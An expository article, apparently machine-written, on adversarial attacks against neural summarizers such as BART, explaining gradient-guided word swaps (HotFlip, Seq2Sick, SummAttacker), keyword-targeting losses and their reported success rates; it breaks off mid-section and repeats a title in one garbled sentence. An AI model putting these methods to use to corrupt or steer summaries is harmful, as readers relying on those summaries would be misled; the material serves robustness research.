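# Attacks on neural text summarizers by synonym substitution and input noise

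## How neural summarizers work and how their output is scored

Automatic summarization turns a document into a shorter text that keeps its main content. Extractive summarizers join passages copied from the document. Abstractive summarizers generate new sentences, which may use words that aren't in the document. Since the mid-2010s, most abstractive summarizers have been sequence-to-sequence neural networks, which take one string of text as input and produce another as output.

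Researchers test how robust these networks are by making a small change to the input, called a perturbation, and measuring how much worse the summary gets. The change may be a swapped word, a misspelling or a scrap of unrelated text. *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with BART, a widely used model from 2019. When a news sentence reported that Barack Obama was imploring voters to support his government's economic policies, BART wrote that he was asking voters to back those policies. When "government" was changed to "party", BART wrote that he was urging voters to back "gop economic policies", meaning those of the rival Republican Party. Most published measurements of this kind date from 2018 to 2024 and concern models of BART's generation or a little older.

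### From document to summary, one token at a time

The model splits the document into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a vector of numbers called its embedding. The network's encoder processes these vectors, and its decoder writes the summary.

*Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) describes the older and simpler design, a recurrent network. The encoder processes the sentence word by word and updates a state, $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$, which combines the embedding $x_t$ of the current word with the previous state. The state after the last word becomes the context vector $c$, which is the decoder's only information about the input sentence. At each step, the decoder uses $c$ and the last word it produced to score every word in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The decoder adds a probable word to the summary and repeats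 these steps until it produces an end marker.

A single vector is a narrow channel for a whole document. Attention widens it by giving the decoder a fresh context vector at every step. *Selective Encoding for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (2017) sets out *Selective Encoding for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (2017)

At each step $t$, the decoder compares its current state with every encoder state $h_i$ and computes an importance score $e_{t,i}$ for each. Softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{t,i}$, and the context vector is the weighted sum $c_t = \sum_i \alpha_{t,i} h_i$.

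*A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (Rush, Chopra and Weston, 2015) calls these weights a soft alignment between input and summary. In the paper's example, the input sentence describes the Russian defense minister calling for a joint front to combat global terrorism, and the model generates "russia calls for joint front against terrorism". To choose the last word, the model uses the input and the preceding few words, and "terrorism" gets the highest score.

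BART and its contemporaries are Transformers, which use attention throughout instead of a running state. Chen and colleagues give the formula for the step that links decoder to encoder:

$$\text{Attn}(q_t, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t K^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

Here $q_t$ is a vector computed from the decoder's state at step $t$, $K$ and $V$ are two sets of vectors computed from the encoder's output, and $d$ is their dimension. The softmax term again holds one weight per input token. An attacker who can read those weights can use them as a rough guide to which words matter most.

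Choosing the most probable token at every step can produce a poor summary overall, so most systems use beam search, which extends several partial summaries at once and keeps the few highest-scoring ones. With either method, each token becomes part of the context for the next, so an early error can change everything after it.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, so that human-written summaries become more probable. The probability of a summary $y$ given a document $x$ is a product over its tokens:

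$$P(y \mid x; \theta) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x; \theta)$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this product. Attacks push the same quantity the other way.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pairs of documents and summaries are scarce compared with plain text, so developers pretrain a model on plain text, using a task that needs no summaries, and then fine-tune it on the pairs.

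Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) pretrained BART by damaging documents and training the model to reconstruct the originals. For the large version, they masked 30% of the tokens by replacing spans of text, three tokens long on average, with a single mask symbol each, and they shuffled the order of the sentences. The encoder processes the damaged text in both directions, and the decoder generates the original from left to right. Fine-tuning for summarization keeps the same network but trains it to produce a summary from an intact article.

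Lewis and colleagues tried training models on text damaged by masking, deletion, shuffling and rotation. None of these methods replaces a correct word with a wrong one, so the training may not prepare a model for misspellings and odd word choices.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) pretrained PEGASUS on a task closer to summarizing. They removed whole sentences from a document and trained the model to write them from the remaining text. They chose the most important sentences, estimating importance by word overlap with the rest of the document. In trials with a smaller model, this worked better than removing random sentences or the opening ones. They also tried training the model to recover individual tokens, some of which had been replaced with random ones. This helped early in pretraining but limited later gains, so they left it out of the final 568-million-parameter model. T5, a third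 model of the period, learned to fill in randomly corrupted spans of text.

### The two test sets

Gigaword is a collection of news articles. Rush and colleagues turned it into a summarization dataset by pairing the first sentence of each article with its headline, which gave about 4 million training pairs. Their script lowercases the text, replaces digits with "#" and replaces rare words with a placeholder, which is why many published examples look odd. Some later work uses the first two sentences as input, including some experiments in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016).

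How long is a Gigaword input? Chen and colleagues give 70 words. Every direct count comes out at less than half of that:

| Source | Text counted | Average input, words |
|---|---|---|
| Rush and colleagues | training set | 31.3 |
| *Selective Encoding for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* | full set of pairs | 31.35 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1,000 sampled inputs | 30.1 |

*Faithful to the Original* (2017) reports an average of 29.7 words per input and 8.8 per headline for the standard Gigaword test set, which has 1,951 pairs after those with empty headlines are removed. About 30 words per input is therefore the right figure, rather than one nearer 70. Two-sentence inputs might explain the higher figure, but the six Gigaword inputs that Chen and colleagues print are all single sentences of fewer than 40 words.

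The difference matters because Chen and colleagues describe their Gigaword attack as changing one word, or 1% of tokens. One word in a 30-word input is about 3.3%. Models that split rare words into pieces count somewhat more tokens than words, but one token is 1% of an input only if the input has 100 tokens.

The inputs in CNN/DailyMail are whole news articles. The 2016 paper on recurrent networks built the dataset from a question-answering collection by restoring the bullet points that the two news sites print with their stories and using them as summaries. The training articles average 766 words, and the summaries average 53 words and between three and four sentences. *Get To The Point* (2017) reports averages of 781 and 56 tokens for its version, so the 700 words per article that Chen and colleagues give is roughly right. Their 5% budget therefore allows about 35 to 40 changed words per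 article. The two attacks differ less in the share of the text they change, about 3% and 5%, than in the number of words.

### Scoring a summary

The standard score is ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a generated summary and a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each variant yields a precision (the share of the generated summary that matches the reference) and a recall (the share of the reference that the summary recovers). Papers usually report the harmonic mean of the two, F1, because recall alone favors long summaries.

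One of the examples from Chen and colleagues is short enough to work out by hand. The input concerns Fidel Ramos, then president of the Philippines, and the reference headline is "philippine president hospitalized may need heart surgery", seven words. One summarizer wrote "philippine president may need heart surgery". All six of its words are in the reference, so precision is 6/6 and recall 6/7:

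$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 6}{6 + 7} = 0.923$$

That is 92.3 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues then changed "spokesman" to "spokesperson" in the input, and the same summarizer wrote "ramos may need heart surgery". Four of these five words match the seven-word reference, so precision is 4/5, recall is 4/7, and ROUGE-1 is 66.7. ROUGE-2 falls from 72.7 to 60.0, and ROUGE-L changes exactly as ROUGE-1 does. The scores drop steeply even though the second headline is as true as the first.

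Averages over a test set are much lower than 92. PEGASUS reached a ROUGE-1 of 39.1 on clean Gigaword inputs, which means three or four matching words in a nine-word headline. Each matching word adds about 11 points, so a 4-point drop in the average means roughly one lost match in every three headlines. On CNN/DailyMail, Lewis and colleagues report 44.16 for BART and 40.42 for copying an article's first three sentences. A 4-point loss there would erase BART's advantage over copying.

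Scores also depend heavily on the sample. The *Selective Encoding* model scored 36.15 on the standard Gigaword test set and 46.86 on a fresh sample of 2,000 pairs. Only comparing scores on clean and perturbed versions of the same documents gives a useful measure of robustness.

Two newer metrics are designed to avoid relying on exact word matches. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced a score that uses embeddings from a language model to pair each token with the most similar token in the other text, then averages the similarities. QuestEval measures how much of the information needed to answer questions about a document is in its summary.

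### What counts as an attack

Chen and colleagues define an attack as a search problem. Given a document $x$, its reference summary $y$ and a model with parameters $\theta$, the attacker looks for

$$\hat{x}^* = \underset{\hat{x}:\ R(\hat{x}, x) \le \epsilon}{\text{argmax}} \; -\log P(y \mid \hat{x}; \theta)$$

The attacker looks for the input $\hat{x}$ that makes the reference summary least probable while differing from the original by no more than the budget $\epsilon$. $R$ measures the size of the change, for instance as the number of changed words. It does not measure meaning, so the attacker must also restrict the choice of substitutes to get a true adversarial example, one that a human reader would take to mean the same as the original.

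Cheng and colleagues penalize large changes to the input instead of setting a fixed limit on them. They measure success against the model's original output, so the attacker doesn't need a human-written reference. They also point out that text is harder to attack than images because a word can't be changed by an invisibly small amount, as a pixel can.

Trying every possibility is feasible only when an attack changes very few words. With ten candidate substitutes per word, a 30-word sentence has 300 one-word variants, while a 766-word article has more than $10^{100}$ variants with 38 words changed. Practical attacks therefore use shortcuts to choose which words to change, and aim for a good result rather than the best one.

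Accidental noise, such as typing errors and stray web addresses, is not chosen to exploit the model that will process the text. A noise test therefore estimates how a summarizer performs on typical bad input, while an attack searches for the worst input it can find. One damaging word found by an attacker is weak evidence of how often a random typo will do the same harm.

Attacks also differ in the access they require. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small shift in each word's embedding would change the probability of the summary. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and see the output, and has to find the vulnerable words by trial and error. SummAttacker, the method of Chen and colleagues, is a white-box attack because it uses BART's attention weights and gradients.

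## The first attacks: gradient search for a few damaging words

Researchers attacked image classifiers before summarizers, and the first text attacks borrowed from that work. For an image, the attacker computes how the model's loss depends on each pixel, then shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, which still leaves a valid image.

Text doesn't allow this, because a model has embeddings only for the words in its vocabulary. A small step from the embedding of "president" almost never leads to the embedding of another word. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) kept its perturbations in embedding space. They improve training, but they don't correspond to any text that an attacker could submit.

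An obvious fix is to let the vectors move freely and then replace each one with the nearest real word. Gong and colleagues tried this on text classifiers in 2018. Their method replaced every token, and *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) describes the output as word salad. Cheng and colleagues tried the same fix on a summarizer, to force chosen words into the summary, and it failed on all 100 Gigaword inputs. The search finds a point in embedding space that would produce the chosen words, but real words are sparse in a space of several hundred dimensions, so the nearest one can be too far from that point to have the same effect.

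### Ranking every swap with one gradient

The alternative is to start from real words and use the gradient only to choose among them. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) did this for a classifier of movie reviews. For each word it looked for the dictionary word whose embedding differed from the original's in the directions that the gradient indicated, comparing only plus and minus signs. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the size of the gradient as well, which gives an estimate of how much each swap would raise the loss. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, wrote the rule for translation models in this form:

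$$\underset{1 \le i \le n,\ \hat{w} \in \mathcal{V}}{\text{argmax}} \; (\hat{\mathbf{w}} - \mathbf{w}_i)^\top \, \nabla_{\mathbf{w}_i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the embedding of the current word at position $i$, $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the embedding of a candidate from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is a loss that grows as the output gets worse. The difference in brackets is the change in embedding that the swap would cause. Its dot product with the gradient is a first-order estimate of the rise in loss, which treats the loss as linear near the current word.

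Suppose embeddings had two dimensions and the gradient at some word were (2, −1). The rule would pick a substitute that moves the embedding by (0.5, 0.1), which scores 0.9, over one that moves it by (1.0, 1.5), which scores 0.5. The second substitute is much further from the original, but most of its movement is in a direction that lowers the loss.

HotFlip uses an equivalent formula based on one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector represents a word as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary. The formula subtracts the loss's derivative at the old word's place from its derivative at the new word's place. The model multiplies the one-hot vector by the embedding table to get an embedding, so each derivative is the dot product of the corresponding word's embedding with the gradient.

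Michel and colleagues used a vocabulary of 40,000 words, so a 30-word input has about 1.2 million possible single-word swaps. An exact search would run the model once for each swap, while the first-order rule ranks them all after one run of the model and one gradient computation.

The attacker gives up accuracy, because the estimate is reliable only for small jumps and replacing a word is rarely a small jump. The estimate also covers only one swap at a time. For several swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each change and use beam search to keep the most promising altered texts. Michel and colleagues choose the best swap at each step and keep no alternatives.

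A sequence-to-sequence model also needs a loss that covers a whole output. Michel and colleagues maximize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\hat{x}, y) = \sum_{t} \log\big(1 - p(y_t \mid \hat{x}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big)$$

which rises as the model becomes more likely to get the next word wrong after a correct beginning. The negative log-probability used in training would also rise, but the two put their pressure in different places. The gradient of this loss is strongest at words the model is confident about, where a mistake is furthest away, while the training loss pushes hardest on words that are already improbable.

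HotFlip worked best when it changed single characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to attack a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics, changing at most 10% of the characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label of a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%. With beam search, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the stories. So discrete input offers little protection by itself, at least when the attacker can use misspellings that readers still understand.

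### The two goals of Seq2Sick

Seq2Sick, the attack by Cheng and colleagues, first appeared in 2018 and was revised in 2020. It was an early attempt to control what a summarizer writes as well as to spoil it. The paper set two goals, both harder than making any change at all in the output. It left out that easiest goal because the method reached it every time and the changed word might be no more than "the".

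The first is a summary that differs from the original summary at every position. Let $s_t$ be the original word at position $t$, and let $z_t^{(y)}$ be the decoder's score for word $y$ at that position, before softmax. The attack minimizes

$$L_{\text{non-overlapping}} = \sum_{t=1}^{M} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{y \ne s_t} z_t^{(y)}\Big\}$$

This is a hinge loss, so called because its graph slopes down and then goes flat. If the original word scores 7.0 and its best rival 5.5, the position contributes 1.5, and the attack lowers the loss by narrowing the gap. Once the rival leads by the margin $\epsilon$, the term stays at $-\epsilon$ and its gradient vanishes, so the search focuses on positions where the original word still scores higher.

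The second goal is a summary that contains certain keywords, wherever they fall. One well-chosen word can reverse a report. In the authors' illustration, a German sentence in which a policeman helps protesters needs only "verhaftet" (arrests) in place of "hilft" (helps). For keywords $k_1, \dots, k_{|K|}$ the loss is

$$L_{\text{keywords}} = \sum_{i=1}^{|K|} \min_{t} \Big\{ m_t\Big( \max\big\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{y \ne k_i} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k_i)}\big\} \Big) \Big\}$$

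The inner part is the same hinge with the difference reversed, since the keyword must now score higher than every other word. The minimum over $t$ picks the position where the keyword is closest to having the highest score.

Without the function $m_t$, two keywords can both score near the top at the same position, which makes the loss small even though the decoder can write only one of them there. The mask $m_t$ prevents this by returning infinity for any position where another keyword already scores highest, so the remaining keywords must go elsewhere. Four of the five Seq2Sick authors had already used this mask in an attack on image captioning systems. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of "dog" and "cat" competing to be the second word of a caption. Its formula does not mask a keyword at a position where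 that keyword itself scores highest. The formula printed for Seq2Sick omits this exception, although the accompanying explanation makes clear that it was intended.

### Keeping the changes few and the words real

Either loss alone would let the attack rewrite the whole input. Cheng and colleagues therefore add two penalties and a constraint. With $x_i$ for the embedding of input word $i$, $\delta_i$ for its shift and $\mathbb{W}$ for the set of real word embeddings, the full problem is

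$$\min_{\delta}\ L(X + \delta) + \lambda_1 G(\delta) + \lambda_2 D(\delta) \quad \text{with every } x_i + \delta_i \in \mathbb{W}$$

where the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each penalty counts, and the penalties are

$$G(\delta) = \sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad D(\delta) = \sum_i \min_{w \in \mathbb{W}} \|x_i + \delta_i - w\|_2$$

The first penalty is a group lasso. Image attacks usually penalize the squared length of the whole perturbation, which adds almost nothing for tiny shifts and so spreads the change over every pixel. In text, shifting every word would mean replacing nearly every word. The group lasso sums the unsquared lengths of the shifts, one per word, so even a tiny shift adds to the penalty in proportion to its length. At each iteration, the algorithm shortens every $\delta_i$ by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it was shorter than that,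 so most words end up unchanged.

The constraint addresses the problem that made the nearest-word method fail. The algorithm projects each shifted vector onto the closest embedding in the vocabulary after every iteration, rather than only once at the end, and continues from there. The search therefore never gets far from actual text.

The second penalty, called gradient regularization, pulls the vectors toward regions where words exist. It equals zero at any valid solution, because every vector there corresponds to a word. It matters only during the search, when a gradient step would otherwise move a vector into an empty region with no nearby word to project to.

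Seq2Sick can change all positions together, whereas HotFlip makes one swap and then looks for the next. Each Seq2Sick iteration needs one gradient computation, and the slow part is the search for nearest words.

### What the attack achieved

Cheng and colleagues attacked a recurrent summarizer with attention in the decoder and two layers of 500 LSTM units each (long short-term memory, whose gates help the network retain information across a sentence). They trained it on 380,000 Gigaword pairs, about a tenth of those available. The test inputs were 1,000 from Gigaword and two smaller news sets from the Document Understanding Conferences, DUC2003 with 624 inputs and DUC2004 with 500. They drew the keywords at random from the output vocabulary, leaving out words like "a" and "the", and counted an attack as successful only if every keyword appeared in the output.

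The table gives the share of successful attacks, with the average number of changed input words in brackets.

| Goal | Gigaword | DUC2003 | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different word at every position | 86.0% (2.17) | 85.2% (2.90) | 84.2% (2.50) |
| One keyword | 99.8% (2.04) | 99.6% (2.25) | 99.6% (2.21) |
| Two keywords | 96.5% (4.96) | 87.6% (5.57) | 87.8% (5.1) |
| Three keywords | 43.0% (8.86) | 38.3% (9.35) | 37.4% (9.3) |

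The paper's abstract reports high success with fewer than three changed words, but this is true only of the first two rows of the table. Attacks with two keywords change five words, a sixth of an average Gigaword input. Attacks with three keywords change nearly nine words, or 29%, and still fail more than half the time.

The figure in the first row also needs careful reading, because the test compares words position by position. In one of the published successes, the original summary was "asia 's leaders are a man of the world" and the new one was "a vision for the world". The words "a", "the" and "world" appear in both, but in different positions, and the ROUGE-1 between the two summaries is about 43. A summary that only gained a word at the front would usually count as completely different by the same test. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often the attack replaced the summary's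 content, and the true rate is probably lower.

Other successes are more convincing. In a sentence about Slobodan Milosevic recalling his army, replacing the verb "ordered" with the name "jean-sebastien" changed the summary from "milosevic orders army back to barracks" to "nato may not attack kosovo". But the substitution also left the clause about Milosevic and his army without a verb, so it no longer makes sense.

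### The substitutes need not be synonyms

Neither HotFlip's rule nor the Seq2Sick objective requires a replacement word to have the same meaning as the original. Seq2Sick's penalty on distance favors words with similar embeddings, but Cheng and colleagues concede that similar embeddings don't guarantee similar meanings. For example, the attack changed "asia" to "lynn" to get the "vision for the world" summary.

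The keyword attacks raise a further doubt. For the pair "police arrest", the attack turned "north korea is entering its fourth winter" into "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the model wrote "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". Both the input and the summary are nonsense, but "police arrest" is a fair condensation of "detectives" and "apprehended". Another attack inserted the words "cops cops". The paper notes that the inserted words tend to occur with the keywords in the training data, and concludes that the model has learned the association without learning where to focus. A simpler reading is that the summary reflects, more or less faithfully, what the attacker put into the text.

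They defend their altered inputs with two checks. In the first, a commercial sentiment classifier assigned a different label to only 2.2% of 500 altered DUC2003 sentences. This is weak evidence, since replacing Asia with Lynn can leave a sentence's sentiment unchanged. The second check used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. On DUC2003 it rose from 102 for the original sentences to 114 for the position-by-position attack, 160 for one keyword and 352 for two. They take these scores as a sign that the attacks preserved the syntax. The rise to 114 supports that conclusion, but the rise to 352, more than triple the original perplexity, does not.

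HotFlip also tested word swaps meant to preserve meaning, using a word-level sentiment classifier. Ebrahimi and colleagues left common function words unchanged and allowed other swaps only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction). They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right. That figure doesn't transfer to summarizers, because a two-way label is harder to change than the wording of a headline. But it suggests that much of the effect of unrestricted word swaps comes from changing what the sentence means. Michel and colleagues built a test for whether an attack preserves meaning, and SummAttacker later took its substitutes from a language model to make them more plausible.

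### Are summarizers harder to attack than image classifiers?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that these models are harder to attack than image classifiers, despite the success rates of their own attacks. Their first reason is that the input is discrete, so people can notice even one changed word. Their second is that the output can be almost any sequence of words, whereas an image classifier chooses from perhaps ten or a thousand labels. They draw the comparison with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced three strong attacks on image classifiers. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), all three succeeded every time against a defense that researchers then took seriously. One of the three limits the number of changed pixels, which is the closest equivalent in images to limiting the number of changed words.

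Systems with continuous input and free-form output make it possible to separate the two reasons. Attacks on these systems succeed, which suggests that a large output space does not protect a model by itself. The captioning attack made a system produce an exact caption, chosen in advance, for 95.8% of 1,000 images, and three chosen keywords for 96.0%, with changes reported as imperceptible. In speech recognition, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, tried ten wrong transcriptions for each of 100 recordings and got the exact target every time. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, considered such perturbations easy for people to hear and produced ones that listeners could not detect, again with 100% success on full sentences.

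The gap between 96.0% and 43.0% for three keywords overstates the effect of discrete input, though. The captioning attack took its keywords from a caption the system had written for another image, so they belonged together and the system could certainly produce them. Seq2Sick used three random words, which might not fit into any sensible headline. The speech system was also an easier target in one respect, because it computes a separate set of letter probabilities for every fiftieth of a second of sound, which gives the attacker fairly direct control over each letter.

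Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue that a captioning system is harder to attack than a classifier. They made adversarial images that fooled the image-recognition part of the system every time, but only 22.4% or 34.5% of them, depending on the method, put a related word into the caption. However, these images had been made to fool a classifier, and an attack designed for captions succeeded nearly always. The low rates are therefore better evidence that an attack needs a suitable loss than that the system is robust.

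The remaining argument, that the input is discrete, is stronger. An attacker who has to use whole words can't hide the change, and one who also has to keep the meaning has few words to choose from. This makes the attack easier to notice, but that doesn't mean the model is more stable. Attacks targeting one keyword still succeeded 99.8% of the time and needed only two changed words.

All these rates were measured on a small recurrent model of a kind that Transformers have since replaced, and the evidence on whether Transformers are more robust is mixed. Cheng and colleagues report that one-keyword attacks succeeded 17% less often on a Transformer and altered the input more, and they infer that the design is more robust. But their Transformer also split words into pieces, so the difference may not be due to the design alone. Michel and colleagues compared the designs with the same vocabulary,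 on French-to-English translation. When they replaced three words per sentence with near neighbors in embedding space, the Transformer lost 18.6% of its translation score and the LSTM lost 15.2%. When they scrambled letters inside three words instead, the Transformer lost 21.8% and the LSTM lost 23.6%.

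## SummAttacker: replacing a word with a plausible substitute

SummAttacker substitutes only words that fit the sentence, whereas HotFlip's rule and Seq2Sick can insert almost any word. Chen and colleagues (2023) built it largely from existing methods. It gets its substitutes from a language model, as *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) did to attack text classifiers. It chooses among them with a rule from AdvGen, which *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* (Cheng, Jiang and Macherey, 2019) used to produce difficult training sentences for translation models. Its main addition is using the summarizer's attention weights to decide which word to replace.

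### Which word to replace

SummAttacker picks the input token with the highest attention weight over all steps of the decoder. If $a_{t,i}$ is the weight of token $i$ at step $t$, the most literal reading of this rule is

$$i^* = \underset{i}{\text{argmax}} \; \max_t \; a_{t,i}$$

The attack then replaces the whole word that contains token $i^*$.

"Over all steps" could also mean a sum, which can lead to a different word. In a summary written in three steps, a token with weights of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05 has the highest single weight, but a token with 0.3 at every step has the larger total, 0.9 against 0.6. The decoder also computes separate weights in each of its 12 layers, and Chen and colleagues don't specify which layer they use, so anyone who reimplements the attack has to choose both a layer and a way to combine weights across steps.

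The attack leaves names of people and places alone to avoid changing the facts of the story, but replacing ordinary nouns can change the facts too. In one of the published examples, gusty winds push a "wildfire" toward a ski resort, and the attack changes "wildfire" to "bonfire".

Attention is a proxy for a word's influence on the summary. A high attention weight shows that the decoder attended heavily to one position at some step, but replacing the word there may not change the summary much. The encoder has already mixed information from the rest of the sentence into each position, so the weight reflects more than that one word. The decoder also multiplies each weight by a value vector, and a large weight on a short vector contributes little.

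Attacks on classifiers usually measure each word's influence directly. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. Li and colleagues replace each word with a mask symbol instead of deleting it. For a summarizer, the equivalent would be the fall in $\log P(y \mid x)$ when the attacker masks word $i$. That takes one extra run of the model per word, about 30 for a Gigaword sentence and more than 700 for a news article. The attention weights need no extra runs because the model already computes them when it writes the summary.

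How much does a good choice of word matter? Li and colleagues tested this on a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another, with 85.1% accuracy on clean inputs:

| Order of replacement | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least influential first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

Even the worst order did most of the damage that the best order did, although it changed more words. But this attack could go on to another word whenever a replacement failed. SummAttacker changes only one word in a Gigaword sentence, so a poor choice should weaken its attack more. Chen and colleagues don't compare attention with random selection, so it is unclear how much the attention weights contribute. AdvGen doesn't use attention weights on the input side, where it picks positions at random.

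The description of the algorithm also covers only one replacement. On CNN/DailyMail the budget is 35 to 40 changed words per article, so the attack presumably continues down the ranking of tokens. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether they recompute the attention weights and gradients after each change. AdvGen changes all its chosen positions in parallel, which takes less computation but doesn't account for how one replacement alters the effect of another.

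### What the language model proposes

Chen and colleagues find substitutes by feeding the tokenized document to BART and taking its $K = 10$ most likely predictions for the attacked word.

The SummAttacker paper doesn't mention masking the word first, and the method it followed leaves the word visible. Li and colleagues explain why with the sentence "I like the cat." If the attacker masks "cat", a language model may well predict "dog", which is just as fluent. If the word stays in place, the predictions tend to be closer to it in meaning. This also takes less computation, because one run of the language model gives predictions for every position in the text.

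If the word is left visible, the model will often predict the word itself. AdvGen explicitly removes the original word from the list. SummAttacker must also remove it, because the ranking rule compares directions of change and an unchanged word has no direction.

Many words consist of several tokens. For these words, the attack combines the most likely predictions for each token and keeps the ten combinations with the lowest perplexity as candidates.

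Chen and colleagues count $c \times K$ combinations for a word of $c$ tokens, but this looks like a slip. They label the step "full permutation" in their diagram, and Li and colleagues, who devised it, count $K^t$ combinations for $t$ tokens. With $K = 10$, a word of three tokens therefore has 1,000 combinations, not 30. The product $c \times K$ is the size of the table of predictions from which the attack builds the combinations.

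The attack then removes stop words (very common words such as "the") and antonyms, using a standard software library and synonym dictionaries. Li and colleagues explain that antonyms must be filtered out because a language model does not distinguish them from synonyms. For example, "good" and "bad" fit most of the same sentences.

The remaining words are probable in this position. They usually make a grammatical sentence, but the procedure doesn't check that the sentence keeps its meaning. In an example from BERT-Attack, "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies", a change no antonym filter would catch. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the candidates are sometimes antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it.

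### How the older attacks found their candidates

PWWS, a 2019 attack on classifiers, looks up synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. According to *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019), it then makes the replacement with the highest score, which combines the word's influence with the drop in the classifier's confidence that the synonym causes. TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, takes the 50 nearest neighbors in an embedding space adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It keeps neighbors with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and the same part of speech, then compares embeddings of the whole sentence before and after the swap. BERT-Attack takes its candidates from BERT's predictions, 48 per word in the version that *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text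 Classification* (2021) tested. A dictionary or an embedding table gives the same candidates for a word in every sentence, while a language model adapts them to the context.

None of these sources reliably produces synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories, generated 30 candidates for each by three methods, and checked the candidates against WordNet. The table gives the average number of each type of candidate per list.

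| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, other sense | Antonym | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word masked | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The results support leaving the word visible, which nearly doubled the count of true synonyms, though only from 0.08 to 0.14. (Chiang and Lee class BERT-Attack with the methods that mask the word, but Li and colleagues say they do not mask it.) The antonym filter probably removes few candidates, since only about one in 330 was a listed antonym.

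Taking synonyms from a dictionary doesn't ensure that they fit the sentence. Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS and found that only about 20% were synonyms in the sense the sentence required, while 75% were synonyms of the word in another sense. For example, when a film review says "I highly recommend it", WordNet's only synonym for "recommend" in the right sense is "commend". PWWS also considers "urge", which is a synonym when "recommend" means "advise".

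WordNet's synonym lists are narrow, however. If "commend" is the only accepted substitute for "recommend", the "anything else" category must include many paraphrases that readers would tolerate. The software that decided which sense of a word each sentence required can also make mistakes. The table therefore shows how rarely the candidates are dictionary synonyms. It doesn't measure how often they change what a reader understands, though Chiang and Lee judged most of the remaining words to be unrelated.

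SummAttacker keeps the ten most likely candidates, which are among the 30 most likely. If BART's predictions resemble BERT's, a list of ten therefore contains at most 0.14 dictionary synonyms on average, and at least 86% of the lists contain none, so even a perfect ranking rule couldn't choose a synonym from them. "Plausible substitution" would describe the method better than Chen and colleagues' term, "synonym substitution".

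### Choosing among the candidates

The last step uses the gradient. With $\mathbf{e}(w)$ for the embedding of word $w$, $\mathcal{V}_K$ for the candidate list and $y$ for the reference summary, SummAttacker computes

$$\mathbf{g}_{w_i} = \nabla_{\mathbf{e}(w_i)} \log P(y \mid x; \theta)$$

and replaces $w_i$ with

$$w_i' = \underset{w \in \mathcal{V}_K}{\text{argmax}} \; \cos\big(\mathbf{e}(w) - \mathbf{e}(w_i),\ -\mathbf{g}_{w_i}\big)$$

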